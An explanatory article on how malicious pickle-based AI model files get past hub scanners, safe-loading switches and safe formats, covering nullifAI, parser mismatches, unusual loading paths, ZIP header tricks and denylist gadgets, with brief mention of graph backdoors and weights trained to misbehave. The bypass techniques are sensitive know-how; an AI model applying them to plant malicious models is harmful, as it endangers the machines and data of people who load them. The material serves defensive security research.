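# How malicious AI model files get past scanners, safe-loading switches and safe file formats

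## What a model file contains and what happens when it is loaded

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a set of files. Most of the bytes are weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and the rest specify how a program should combine those numbers with an input to produce an output. Training a large model is expensive, so engineers usually start from one that someone else has trained. They get it from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has over 2.5 million models and 13 million users.

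Some formats for sharing models can run code when a program opens the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists credential theft and reverse shells (connections that give a remote attacker control of a computer) among the payloads that researchers have found in models on Hugging Face. Hubs scan uploads for malicious files, software libraries offer restricted loading modes, and newer formats leave out executable code. Researchers, and in some cases attackers, have found ways past these protections. Most of these methods depend on details of what a model file contains and what a loader does with it.

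### What a saved model consists of

In PyTorch, the framework that most developers use to build neural networks, a network is an ordinary Python object called a "module", which stores its numbers in arrays called tensors. PyTorch's reference note on saving, *Serialization semantics*, recommends saving only the "state dict", a dictionary that gives each tensor a name. For a small layer that normalises three channels of data, the state dict has five entries: the weights, biases, running means and running variances, each a tensor of three numbers, and a counter of the batches processed so far.

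A state dict contains no instructions for using these numbers. The recipient first builds the same layer from code already on their machine and then copies the numbers in. The architecture, or arrangement of the layers, has to come from elsewhere, and its location varies by format. Often it is defined in an installed library, and a small configuration file gives the number and size of the layers. In some formats, the model file instead contains a computational graph, the network of mathematical operations that turns the model's input into its output. A file can also contain code. PyTorch's description of its TorchScript export format shows an archive with a folder of human-readable `.py` files beside the weights.

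PyTorch also lets users save the whole module object rather than its state dict. Since version 1.6, it has saved both as ZIP archives by default. A folder named `data/` holds the raw numbers, and two small entries record the byte order and a version number. The remaining entry, `data.pkl`, describes the saved object: its tensors, their names and shapes, and where their numbers are in `data/`. This entry is the part that runs when the file is loaded, though it may be a tiny fraction of a model of many gigabytes.

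### The pickle machine

The extension `.pkl` stands for pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Comments in Python's source code define a pickle as a program for a virtual machine. Loading the file runs that program, which rebuilds the saved objects in memory, a process called deserialisation.

The machine has a stack, where instructions add and remove objects at the top, and a memo, a numbered store for objects the program will need again. It executes each instruction, called an opcode, once and in order until it reaches `STOP`, then returns the object on top of the stack. There are no loops, conditional instructions or arithmetic. *Never a dill moment* (2021), an article by the security company Trail of Bits, acknowledges that a reader of this description might wonder how such a simple format could be unsafe.

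Two opcodes give the pickle machine access to Python code outside it. `GLOBAL` takes the name of a module (a file or package of Python code) and the name of a class or function in it, imports the module if necessary, and puts the class or function on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) of arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result on the stack.

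For example, a harmless stream of five instructions uses both. PyTorch's state dicts are objects of the class `OrderedDict`, a dictionary that preserves the order of its entries, so loading a pickled state dict has to recreate one. In slides for the Black Hat Asia security conference, Zhou (2024) disassembled a longer stream that contains the same steps.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
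|---|---|---|
| `PROTO 3` | Notes which version of the pickle format follows | empty |
| `GLOBAL collections OrderedDict` | Imports the module `collections` and fetches the class `OrderedDict` from it | the class |
| `EMPTY_TUPLE` | Adds an empty list of arguments | the class, `()` |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the class with no arguments | a new, empty dictionary |
| `STOP` | Takes the dictionary off the stack and returns it | empty |

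Further opcodes would fill the dictionary with names and tensors. The call in the fourth step is safe only because `OrderedDict` is safe to call. By default the machine does not check the name after `GLOBAL`, so it would carry out the same steps for a function that deletes files.

`STACK_GLOBAL`, a later opcode, fetches a function as `GLOBAL` does but takes the two names from the stack, so a tool that reads the stream without executing it has to work out which strings will be there. `NEWOBJ` creates an instance of a class, and `BUILD` sets an object's attributes. According to Kellas and colleagues, `BUILD` also allows delayed attacks, in which a malicious pickle overwrites one of the model's methods and the attacker's code runs after loading, when the victim first uses the model.

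Unlike a scanner, the pickle machine works through the stream as it arrives, without first checking that the whole stream is valid. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes a researcher at the security firm ReversingLabs on this difference, which came to light through two malicious models that used an evasion technique the firm named nullifAI.

### Why loading runs code by design

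Many objects can't be restored just by copying their bytes back into memory. A tensor, for example, needs memory of the right size and type, perhaps on a particular device, and a link between its description and the block of numbers it uses. The simplest general way to restore such an object is to call the function that builds it.

A Python class can arrange this by defining a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. When a program saves an object, the pickler runs that method and writes the function's name, the arguments and a `REDUCE` instruction into the stream. When another program loads the file, the machine calls the function. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a toy library whose tensor class returns a function that reads weights from a file, with the file's name as the argument. Even a harmless copy of that tensor therefore calls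 a function when it is loaded. A loader that refused all calls would prevent this kind of attack, but it would also fail on many legitimate models.

Python's official documentation, *pickle*, explains that the format stores functions and classes by name, without their code. This lets a developer fix a bug in a class and have objects saved under the old version load with the repaired code. It offers only weak protection against attackers, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows. An attacker cannot place a new function in the file, but can name a built-in Python function that runs program text and include that text as an ordinary string. Importing a module can also run code, before anything calls a function in it.

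The same page includes a harmless demonstration that adds an instruction to the front of a saved sentence, telling the computer to print a line on the screen. Loading the modified data prints the line and then returns the original sentence intact. If a model file carried an instruction that showed nothing on the screen, the victim would receive a working model and have no reason to look further.

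Python's developers have long known about this risk. In versions up to 2.2, `REDUCE` could not call most functions unless they had been marked as safe for unpickling. Version 2.3, released in 2003, removed the checks, and the source comments describe the change as "the abandonment of any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. According to the comments, nobody had done the security analysis needed to promise safety, and no use case seemed to justify the effort. The current documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

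PyTorch nevertheless made pickle its official format in 2018, and much of the industry followed, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributes the choice to convenience, because pickle is compact and restores complicated objects with almost no effort from the developer. Pickle was a reasonable choice for researchers who exchanged files with colleagues, but it suits a public hub much less well, because the person loading a file often knows nothing about the person who made it.

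### What the main formats store and allow

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, drops everything except the numbers and their descriptions. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* gives the layout. The first eight bytes hold the length of a header. The header follows, written in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data, and the rest of the file is one continuous block of numbers. Suppose a file holds a single two-by-two tensor named `w`, with each value a 32-bit number that takes up four bytes. The header is then

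`{"w": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 2], "data_offsets": [0, 16]}}`

and the tensor occupies 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes, which matches the distance between the two offsets. A loader reads the header, finds bytes 0 to 15 of the block and interprets them as four numbers. At no point does it look up a function. The format also forbids gaps in the block, limits the header to 100 megabytes, and allows free-form notes only as text strings. It does not check the numbers themselves.

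A safetensors file doesn't contain the model's architecture, so the loading program must supply it. By contrast, the GGML project designed GGUF, a format for running language models locally, to hold all the information needed to load a model in a single file. GGUF therefore has a metadata section made up of keys and values. The metadata usually includes a chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text that the model receives. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* explains that the template is a script in a templating language called Jinja2. A GGUF file with a chat template therefore contains a small program, written for a template engine rather than for Python's pickle machine.

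ONNX stores the weights together with the computational graph, so that a model built in one framework can run in another. Kellas and colleagues write that ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel format both permit operations an attacker could abuse in specific settings, but they knew of no real-world attacks through either. Keras, a high-level library for building neural networks, saves weights with a configuration that describes the layers. Its older files use HDF5, a general scientific data format. Kellas and colleagues list HDF5 among the formats that allow executable metadata or callbacks during loading.

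| Format | What the file stores | What the file can make a program do |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch archive | Weights, and a pickle that describes the saved object | Import and call any function that the pickle names, unless `weights_only` restricts the loader |
| Keras file | Weights, and a configuration that describes the layers | Run code that the configuration carries or refers to, unless `safe_mode` blocks it |
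| ONNX | Weights and the computational graph | Carry out the graph's operations on every input |
| GGUF | Weights and metadata, usually with a chat template | Run the template when it formats a conversation |
| safetensors | Tensors, their names, types and shapes, and optional text notes | Read numbers into memory |

The table describes each format as its designers intended it. With any of these formats, a bug in the program that reads the file can let an attacker do more than the format allows, so the size of that program matters. Hugging Face compares about 400 lines of code for safetensors with 210,000 for HDF5. File names are also an imperfect guide to how a file will be loaded. Liu and colleagues traced the loading functions of NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo, and in all five libraries they found routes that end in a pickle load. Some of these routes go through archives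 or compressed files that do not look like pickles from outside.

### How common pickle still is

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (a repository is a model's page with its files) that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained a pickle file. About 21% offered the model only in pickle format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and that number had risen over the two years of the study.

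The 2.1 billion figure somewhat overstates the danger. Around 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that held both pickle and safetensors versions, whose users may never load the pickle. The firmer figure is the 400 million or more monthly downloads from repositories that offered only pickle. The study identified formats by file extension, so all these numbers are approximate.

Safetensors has since become more widely used. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* calls it the default format for distributing models on the hub, and the PyTorch Foundation took over the project in April 2026 (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, 2026). Pradhan and colleagues still describe pickle as the most popular format, but they rely on the 2025 study rather than a new count, so pickle's share could well be lower today.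 Old pickle files tend to stay available, however, because publishers who convert a model often keep the pickle for users of older software, and conversion between formats does not always work.

### Scanners and safe-loading switches

A static scanner inspects a model file without loading it. It typically lists the functions that a pickle imports and checks them against a denylist of forbidden functions or an allowlist of permitted ones. Hugging Face runs several static scanners on its uploads, including PickleScan, Guardian and one from the security company JFrog, alongside the general malware scanners ClamAV and VirusTotal.

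A dynamic scanner loads the file in a monitored environment and records what happens, such as the requests the process makes to the operating system. This takes more computation than a static scan and needs strict isolation, because loading the file runs any malicious code in it.

A safe-loading switch is a library setting, such as `weights_only` in PyTorch or `safe_mode` in Keras, meant to stop a model file from running code. It acts on the victim's machine when the file is loaded, so it can still block a file that every scanner has passed.

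### The attacker, the victim and three questions about a file

The attacker considered here is an untrusted uploader. Liu and colleagues describe someone who can publish models on a public hub, as any user can, but has no access to the victim's computer. The victim downloads the model and loads it during normal work, to run it, evaluate it or train it further. The victim does not run an unfamiliar program or enter a password. The victim's copies of Python and the machine-learning library are genuine but may contain bugs.

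Calling a file "safe" in this setting can mean several things, and a file may pass on one count and fail on another.

Loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code, and most scanners and safe-loading switches address this danger. The code can harm the computer and whatever the computer can reach, such as stored passwords, other files and the local network, even if the model itself is an exact copy of a good one.

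An ONNX file can load without running any foreign program and still contain a graph backdoor, which is a set of extra operations in the model's graph that change the output when a certain pattern appears in the input. A chat template can also contain added logic, in the form of an extra condition. A list of forbidden Python functions does not help detect either.

A publisher can train bad behaviour into a model's weights without changing its architecture, so the model may not behave as the publisher says. Kellas and colleagues put such manipulation outside the scope of their defence and suggest that other layers of protection deal with it. A safetensors file can contain these weights and still follow every rule of the format, because the loader treats them like any other numbers.

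## Corrupted streams and archives that scanners fail to read

In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained code to open a reverse shell to a fixed internet address. Hugging Face's scanners had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

Both files were PyTorch models, but the uploader had packed them as 7z archives instead of the ZIP archives PyTorch uses. The pickle stream inside each archive began with the malicious call and became invalid shortly afterwards. Loading a corrupted stream like this fails, but only after the instructions before the invalid point have run.

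Either the 7z packing or the break in the stream could have hidden the code. ReversingLabs thought the packing was the likely reason PickleScan had not flagged the files, and the scan results fit that explanation. heise online's *Hugging Face*, a news report on the discovery, describes a screenshot in which the scanners from Protect AI and ClamAV had found no problem and PickleScan had apparently not recognised a pickle. If PickleScan never reached the stream, the break did not affect its result. ReversingLabs' researchers made their own test files to find out whether a break alone would defeat the scanner.

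### The one-byte experiment

The researchers started with a valid pickle that creates a small text file on disk when loaded, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's code. PickleScan correctly flagged it. They then inserted a single byte just before the final `STOP`. That byte is the opcode for a piece of text, which must be followed by a length and then the text, but only the one byte of `STOP` remains.

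PickleScan now stopped with an error and gave no warning about the dangerous function. Python's loader also stopped with an error, but by then the text file was on the disk. The table traces a simplified version of the stream, where `module function` stands for the call.

| Instruction | What the loader does | What PickleScan did before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| `PROTO` | Notes the version of the format | Checks that the instruction is valid |
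| `GLOBAL module function` | Imports the module and fetches the function | Checks validity, without yet comparing the name with the denylist |
| A text string | Puts the string on the stack | Checks validity |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the string as an argument | Checks validity |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the function, which writes the file | Checks validity |
| The inserted byte | Runs out of data and raises an error | Runs out of data and raises an error |
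| Outcome | An error message, and a new file on disk | An error message, and no comparison with the denylist |

ReversingLabs explains that PickleScan validated the whole stream before it looked for forbidden functions. That order doesn't suit pickle files, because the pickle machine runs each instruction as it arrives rather than waiting until it has read the whole file.

The nullifAI files were not very practical as an attack. PyTorch's `torch.load` cannot open a 7z archive by default, so a victim would have had to unpack the file and load its contents some other way. The models also did not imitate any well-known model, and one had a name that was all zeros. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new method. Even in a normal ZIP archive, a corrupted stream never produces a working model. The reverse shell opens before loading fails, and the victim sees an error that they may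 well blame on a bad download.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickle files. Version 0.0.20 also added support for 7z archives, according to the release notes in Safety CLI's *Picklescan*.

A later test suggests that these repairs work. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) ran several scanners on five real malicious files, four of them from the nullifAI incident. PickleScan 0.0.30 and ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, each caught four of the five. The paper gives only the totals, but the most likely miss is the fifth file, which came from a different source and which the researchers had chosen because Hugging Face's scanners missed it. Fickling, an open-source tool for analysing pickles, caught one file, while ClamAV and VirusTotal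 caught none.

### Three parsers and no specification

In the one-byte experiment, both the scanner and the loader treated the file as bad. An attacker would do better with a file that the scanner cannot read but the loader accepts in full, because the victim gets a working model and sees no error. Such a file exploits a parser mismatch, in which the scanner and the loader read the same bytes differently.

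Pickle is prone to mismatches because it has no official specification. Applegate and Kellas (2026) explain in *PickleFuzzer* that the format is defined by the programs that read it, and that Python comes with three of them. These are a loader written in Python, a faster loader written in C that Python normally tries first, and `pickletools`, a disassembler that lists a stream's instructions without executing them. All the public pickle scanners that they knew of rely on `pickletools`. If it rejects a stream that the C loader accepts, the scan fails but the attack still works.

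A program written to look for such streams generates random, well-formed pickles, by default of up to 20 instructions, and gives each one to all three parsers. It records every case in which one parser raises an error and another does not, and compares what the two loaders hold in memory at the end. In a week, it produced more than 42 million pickles that at least one parser rejected and another accepted. These and a much smaller number of memory differences reduced to 13 distinct discrepancies, all of which appeared within the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger inputs found one more. A researcher who spent about 60 hours reading the code also found 14, ten of them the same. Each method missed four that the other found, so there are probably more.

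Five of the program's 14 discrepancies make `pickletools` fail on a file that at least one loader accepts, and Applegate and Kellas judged that attackers could use four of them to get past scanners. In one of these four, both loaders accepted whole numbers in hexadecimal (base 16) as well as decimal, but `pickletools` accepted only decimal and raised an error for anything else. The researchers used this difference to get a call to a forbidden function past PickleScan without an alert.

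By publication in May 2026, Python's developers had fixed three of the four. The fourth, which involves how the C loader reads certain text arguments, was still open. Because `pickletools` is part of Python, a fix helps a scanner only after its operator installs a Python version that includes the fix.

A scanner's developer could try to avoid these errors by copying a loader's behaviour exactly, but the two loaders also differ from each other. In nine of the 14 discrepancies, only the C loader behaved differently from the rest.

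### Loading paths that scanners did not follow

A scanner can also fail because it never reaches the pickle. In August 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that the five libraries they had traced can load a pickle through 22 paths, each with its own sequence of unpacking steps.

Some of these paths are little known. Joblib, a library that many people use to save scikit-learn models, can compress files in six ways, and its loader decompresses them automatically. PyTorch can no longer save models in its old tar-based format, but at the time of the study it could still load them. A model for NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models, can be a tar archive with a compressed Joblib file inside.

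Liu and colleagues built a malicious file for each path. For the payload, they chose a direct call to a function on every scanner's denylist, so a miss would mean that the scanner had not reached or understood the pickle. They tested PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5 and two online services on Hugging Face, one based on PickleScan and one run by Protect AI. Nineteen of the 22 paths got past all four. Protect AI's service did best, handling the other three, though not all of them completely.

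Many of the 22 paths are similar. Six are Joblib's compression methods, and six more are the same methods inside a NeMo archive. A scanner that could decompress those formats and look inside nested archives would cover more than half of the list, but scanners have been slow to add these abilities. Ohayon and colleagues rebuilt compressed and nested samples from the study and found that existing scanners succeeded almost exclusively on plain pickle files. When Pradhan and colleagues re-tested the study's attacks in July 2026, PickleScan and ModelScan missed all three loading-path samples.

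Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the scanners' developers and to the makers of the libraries. Protect AI acknowledged several reports, including those on nested ZIP files and Joblib compression, and upgraded its online scanner. The libraries' maintainers disagreed about whether there was anything to fix:

- The Keras team closed one path, a NumPy archive inside a Keras archive, in version 3.9.0.
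- The team behind TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on servers, replied that PyTorch files inside its own archives were an intentional feature.
- NVIDIA closed the path from NeMo to Joblib but put off the path from NeMo to PyTorch for a year, because it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable".

These replies make sense from the maintainers' side, because the library is supposed to load pickles and closing a path can break customers' existing models. Scanner developers therefore cannot expect the list of paths to shrink much, and have to keep up with every format the libraries still read.

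### Errors that stop the scanner but not the loader

Liu and colleagues also looked for mismatches using a method they call exception-oriented programming. They searched the code of PickleScan, ModelScan and the libraries these scanners depend on for places where the program raises an error. They then tried to build a file that would trigger each error, and kept the files that a machine-learning library could still load.

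It produced nine working cases. Two affected both scanners, one affected only ModelScan, and six came from `zipfile`, Python's standard library for reading ZIP archives. Seven of the nine got past all four scanners.

One scanner failure in the pickle stream itself involved `STACK_GLOBAL`, the opcode that takes a module name and a function name from the stack. A static scanner has no stack, so PickleScan and ModelScan searched backwards through the earlier instructions for the two names. The search skipped the first instruction in the stream, which is normally `PROTO` and contains no name, but `PROTO` is optional. If a stream began with one of the names instead, the scanner found only one of the two, raised an error and quit. The loader had both names on its stack, so it continued loading the file.

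OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, notes that the flaw also affected Hugging Face's online scanners. The fix extends the search by one position. PickleScan has included it since version 0.0.27, released on 10 August 2025 according to the release list in piwheels' *picklescan*.

ZIP archives can be exploited in a similar way because they store some information twice. For example, each file's name appears in a header directly before its data and again in a directory at the end of the archive. GitLab's *Zip Exploit Crashes Picklescan But Not PyTorch* (2025) describes a model archive in which the two names differed. Python's `zipfile` raised an error at the mismatch, which crashed PickleScan, but PyTorch loaded the model because it has its own, less strict ZIP reader.

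`zipfile` correctly rejected an inconsistent archive, and most programs benefit from that strictness. A scanner is different because it has to predict what another program will do with the file.

### PickleScan's repairs

The mismatched file name was one of four PickleScan flaws that the software security company Sonatype reported in early 2025. Another flaw let an attacker change a few bits in the ZIP headers so that PickleScan could not open the file but PyTorch still could. PickleScan 0.0.23, released in March 2025, fixed all four. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-1945*, the developers fixed the ZIP header flaw by replacing `zipfile` with their own reader, `RelaxedZipFile`, which tolerates the altered bits.

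The new reader did not stop every ZIP case. Liu and colleagues tested version 0.0.26, which came out a month later. Seven of their nine cases got past every scanner, and only three came from outside `zipfile`, so at least four ZIP cases must have worked against the repaired version.

JFrog's researchers then found three more flaws and reported them to PickleScan's maintainers on 29 June 2025. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) rates each 9.3 out of 10 for severity. PickleScan 0.0.31 fixed all three in early September.

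CVE-2025-10156, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, concerned checksums. A ZIP archive stores a checksum for each file so that a reader can detect damage. PickleScan raised an error when the checksum was wrong and examined nothing further, while PyTorch is built to skip the check by default. CIRCL's *PickleScan Security Bypass via Bad CRC in ZIP Archive* (2025) traces the vulnerability to `RelaxedZipFile`, a reader meant to be more tolerant, which accepted the altered bits but still rejected a bad checksum.

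CVE-2025-10155 arose because PickleScan gave a file's extension priority over its contents when choosing how to parse it, whereas PyTorch looks at the contents. If someone gave a plain pickle an extension such as `.bin`, PickleScan treated it as a PyTorch archive, failed to parse it and returned an error, but PyTorch recognised the pickle and ran it. Corgea's *Picklescan Bypass is Possible via File Extension Mismatch* shows corrected code in which PickleScan tries a pickle scan on any file that it cannot identify as another type. One of the four flaws Sonatype reported had also come from relying on file extensions, so this was the second such repair in six months.

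The third flaw, CVE-2025-10157, was in how PickleScan compared module names. JFrog's *PickleScan Unsafe Globals Check Bypass via Submodule Imports* (2025) explains that the scanner read the file correctly but required an exact match, so a submodule of a forbidden package did not match the package's own entry.

Another parser mismatch remained until 2026. PyTorch files in the format that preceded ZIP begin with a "magic number", a fixed value that identifies the file type. GitLab's *Picklescan (scan_pytorch) Bypass via dynamic eval MAGIC_NUMBER* (2026) explains that PickleScan looked for the number written out among the first instructions, while PyTorch loaded the first pickle in the file and checked the value it returned. If the pickle calculated the number by calling a function, PyTorch got the right value but PickleScan did not find it.

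The demonstration in GCVE's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) loads the file with `weights_only` turned off, so the attack requires that the victim has disabled that switch or uses a version of PyTorch that leaves it off by default. CIRCL's *GHSA-cc5p-54x3-hcf8* (2026) lists PickleScan 1.0.3, released in February 2026, as the first version with a fix. Liu and colleagues had published the same weakness in August 2025, about six months before the fix. Another advisory, Corgea's *PickleScan has multiple stdlib modules with direct RCE not in blocklist*, applies to version 1.0.3 itself, but it is about gaps in the denylist.

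Each repair made PickleScan behave a little more like PyTorch, which is useful because a scanner that can read a file can report what is wrong with it. But these repairs fix only the differences that someone has already found and reported, and a change to PyTorch's loader can create new ones. Scanner developers can search for differences before attackers do. Cisco, for example, built a generator of malformed and unusual pickles to test its own scanner.

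### Treating an unreadable file as unsafe

The parsing errors described above did not go unnoticed by the scanner. PickleScan raised an error in each case, but the error did not count as a warning. For the file with the calculated magic number, GCVE's record shows an error message followed by this summary:

| Line in PickleScan's summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Scanned files | 0 |
| Infected files | 0 |
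| Dangerous globals | 0 |

The full output shows that the scan failed, but a program that reads only the number of infected files will treat the model as clean.

A scanner should treat any file it cannot read as unsafe and report anything it found before the error, which would have stopped all of these files. Reporting early findings is enough to handle the one-byte experiment, because the forbidden function appears in the stream well before the broken instruction. A scanner that compares names as it reads can identify the threat and report it. A ZIP archive that the scanner cannot open produces no early findings, so only the default verdict of "unsafe" protects the user. That default also works against undiscovered mismatches, provided they cause an error.

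PickleScan's exit codes let operators block models whose scans fail. According to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, it exits with code 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found malware and 2 if the scan failed. Operators choose how their own software responds to each code. Software that blocks a model only on code 1 lets through models whose scans failed, so it needs to accept only code 0 to keep them out. JFrog recommends this stricter policy to organisations and advises them to remove a model immediately if its scan fails for any reason.

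A scanner may also run out of time or reach a limit on how much it will read. The scanner described in PyPI's *Standalone pickle security scanner extracted from ModelAudit* downgrades its result to "partial" after a set number of opcodes, one million by default. Under the same rule, a partial result should not count as a pass, because an attacker could put the malicious call after the point where the scanner stops.

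Files that a scanner skips are harder to deal with, because skipping a file causes no error. PickleScan apparently did not recognise the nullifAI models as pickles, and a scanner that cannot decompress a Joblib file may ignore it. A hub cannot block everything that its pickle scanner skips, since most repositories also contain images, text and configuration files. It would have to work out which files a machine-learning library might load as a model, and it cannot rely on file extensions to do so.

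The rule also fails if the scanner reads a file without an error but misunderstands it. Applegate and Kellas could not measure how often this happens with `pickletools`. Their program compared final memory contents only between the two loaders, because `pickletools` is a disassembler and does not build objects. A dynamic scanner depends much less on reading the stream correctly, because it loads the file.

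### The cost in false alarms

Harmless files can also fail to parse, for example because an upload was cut short or the publisher put a password on the archive. According to its release notes, PickleScan 0.0.24 "degrades gracefully" on password-protected ZIP files, but it still cannot inspect their contents. Even valid pickles can cause errors. `pickletools` raises one if objects are left on the stack when the stream reaches `STOP`, although both loaders accept this. Applegate and Kellas list the discrepancy as not fixed. A scanner that treated this error as a sign of danger would block models that load correctly.

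The downside of the rule depends on how many harmless uploads are unreadable, and the usual false positive rates do not measure this. They mostly measure how often a scanner flags functions in files it has read, and they vary enormously with the choice of files. In tests by Ohayon and colleagues, PickleScan flagged all the harmless models in their own collection of 648, but only about 7% of those in another collection. Pradhan and colleagues found that it flagged none of 3,000 harmless models, while Fickling flagged 2,834 of them. Part of the difference arises because Pradhan and colleagues kept only models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed.

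Blocking every file that a scanner cannot read could produce many false alarms on a large hub, even if few harmless files are unreadable. Suppose a hub receives 100,000 harmless pickle files, 0.5% of them unreadable, and ten malicious ones that are all unreadable. The rule would block 500 harmless files and ten malicious ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

Hugging Face's version of PickleScan shows users the functions that a model imports and leaves them to judge the unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which users who see repeated harmless warnings may stop reading them. JFrog also thinks strict allowlists can push developers to bypass or disable security controls.

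False alarms about unreadable files should be easier to resolve than alarms about forbidden functions, though. A publisher whose model needs a forbidden function may have to redesign the model or persuade the scanner's developers to change their list. If a scanner cannot parse a harmless file, the publisher can often just save the model again with a current version of the library. A hub can also label the file "could not be read" instead of "malicious", which tells the publisher what to fix without accusing anyone.

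Abandoned models are the exception, because nobody is left to re-save them. Someone else would have to load the old file in an isolated environment and convert it. Until then, a hub that followed the rule would keep the file blocked.

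## Why lists of forbidden and permitted functions fail

A scanner that reads every byte of a pickle exactly as the loader does must still classify the file as safe or dangerous. Most scanners do this by checking the names of imported functions against lists of forbidden or permitted ones. Ohayon and colleagues call this approach "shallow" because it covers little beyond the imports.

PickleScan and ModelScan use a denylist, PyTorch's restricted loader uses an allowlist, and Hugging Face's version of PickleScan combines the two. The table shows how each approach treats three names, the last two of which are made up.

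| Name in the pickle | Denylist | Allowlist | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| `collections OrderedDict`, a permitted class | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `shell run_command`, a forbidden function | Blocks | Blocks | Warns the user |
| `toolbox summarise`, on neither list | Passes | Blocks | Shows the name and leaves the user to judge |

Python has far more functions like `summarise` than any list can cover. Hugging Face says in its documentation that it does not actively audit Python packages for safety and maintains its lists "in a best-effort manner".

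### Harmful operations inside ordinary functions

Only a few of Python's built-in functions directly run program text or system commands, and scanners put the well-known ones on a denylist. But many libraries call these functions for good reasons. A mathematics library may evaluate a formula a user typed, and a testing tool may start another program. If an attacker can choose the formula or the program, the library function becomes a gadget, an ordinary function that can do harm and is missing from the denylist.

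Suppose the imaginary `toolbox` library contains this function, where `evaluate` stands for a built-in function that every scanner forbids:

`def summarise(text):`
`    cleaned = text.strip()`
`    return evaluate(cleaned)`

A pickle that calls `summarise` contains the name `toolbox summarise` and a string. The call to `evaluate` is in the copy of `toolbox` on the victim's computer, not in the pickle, so a scanner could read the pickle perfectly and still not find the forbidden function. To block the file, the scanner's developers would have to know about `summarise` in advance.

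Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, argues in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that an effective denylist would have to cover the imports of virtually every Python library, which it considers impossible in practice. Its researchers also uploaded a test file to Hugging Face. The file used an unlisted function to download a different model that an attacker could control. The scanners did not flag the file, and the company has not disclosed the function.

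### PickleCloak's search for gadgets

Liu and colleagues built a tool called PickleCloak to search for gadgets systematically. A gadget works only if the victim has the library that contains it, so they searched the built-in libraries of Python 3.10 and three widely used packages, NumPy, SymPy and pandas. Installing PyTorch usually installs NumPy and SymPy too.

The tool first splits each library into functions and works out which values in each function depend on which others. In the toy example, `text` determines `cleaned`, and `evaluate` receives `cleaned`, so whoever supplies `text` controls what `evaluate` runs. A function that always evaluates the same string gives the caller no such control, so the tool discards it. This step reduced about 1,800 functions containing a risky call to 447 candidates.

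A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then read each candidate's code and wrote a test call. PickleCloak ran the call and checked whether it had the intended effect. If the call failed, the tool sent the error message to the model for another attempt. The model produced 108 apparent successes, and the researchers confirmed 104 of them by hand. They found 29 more, partly by going through the model's failures.

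About half of the resulting 133 gadgets could run arbitrary code. Most of the others could read or write files. Four were helpers, which give a pickle access to functions it could not otherwise reach but do no damage themselves. More than half of the 133 came from Python's own libraries, which are on every victim's machine.

The true number is almost certainly higher. Liu and colleagues checked 150 of the roughly 1,350 functions their tool had discarded and found eight that were potentially exploitable. At that rate, the tool would have missed about 70. The search also covered only three of the many packages a machine-learning engineer is likely to have installed.

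To test scanners, the researchers put each of the 133 gadgets in a plain pickle file that every scanner could read. PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's version of PickleScan missed all or nearly all of them. Protect AI's online scanner did best but still missed 89%.

The result for Hugging Face's scanner depends on what counts as a miss. Liu and colleagues counted a miss when the scanner only listed a gadget's name and left the user to judge it. In later tests, Pradhan and colleagues counted a "suspicious" label from the same scanner as a detection. Liu's stricter count seems closer to what most users experience, because many gadgets have harmless-sounding names and a user would have to read the library's source code to find out what they do.

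### Repairing a denylist one name at a time

PickleScan's developers have kept adding names to its denylist, but new gaps have kept appearing. Snyk's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs Affecting picklescan package* (2026) records one from 18 February 2026, which version 1.0.3 fixed. Snyk credits it to Peng Zhou, one of the researchers behind PickleCloak.

A more serious one came thirteen days later. Snyk's *Permissive List of Allowed Inputs Affecting picklescan package* (2026) describes a function missing from PickleScan's denylist. The function is in Python's standard library, and it takes the name of another function as text and returns that function. A pickle could therefore import only this function and pass it a forbidden name as an ordinary string, which the scanner did not check against the denylist. A GitLab advisory that appears to concern the same flaw rates its severity 10 out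 of 10, because an attacker could use it to bypass every entry on the list. PickleScan 1.0.4 fixed the flaw.

By late November 2025, before either of these reports, Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects security advisories, listed 39 for PickleScan, covering parsing errors as well as missing names. The number partly reflects how closely researchers examine the tool, so it does not show that PickleScan is worse than scanners that receive less attention.

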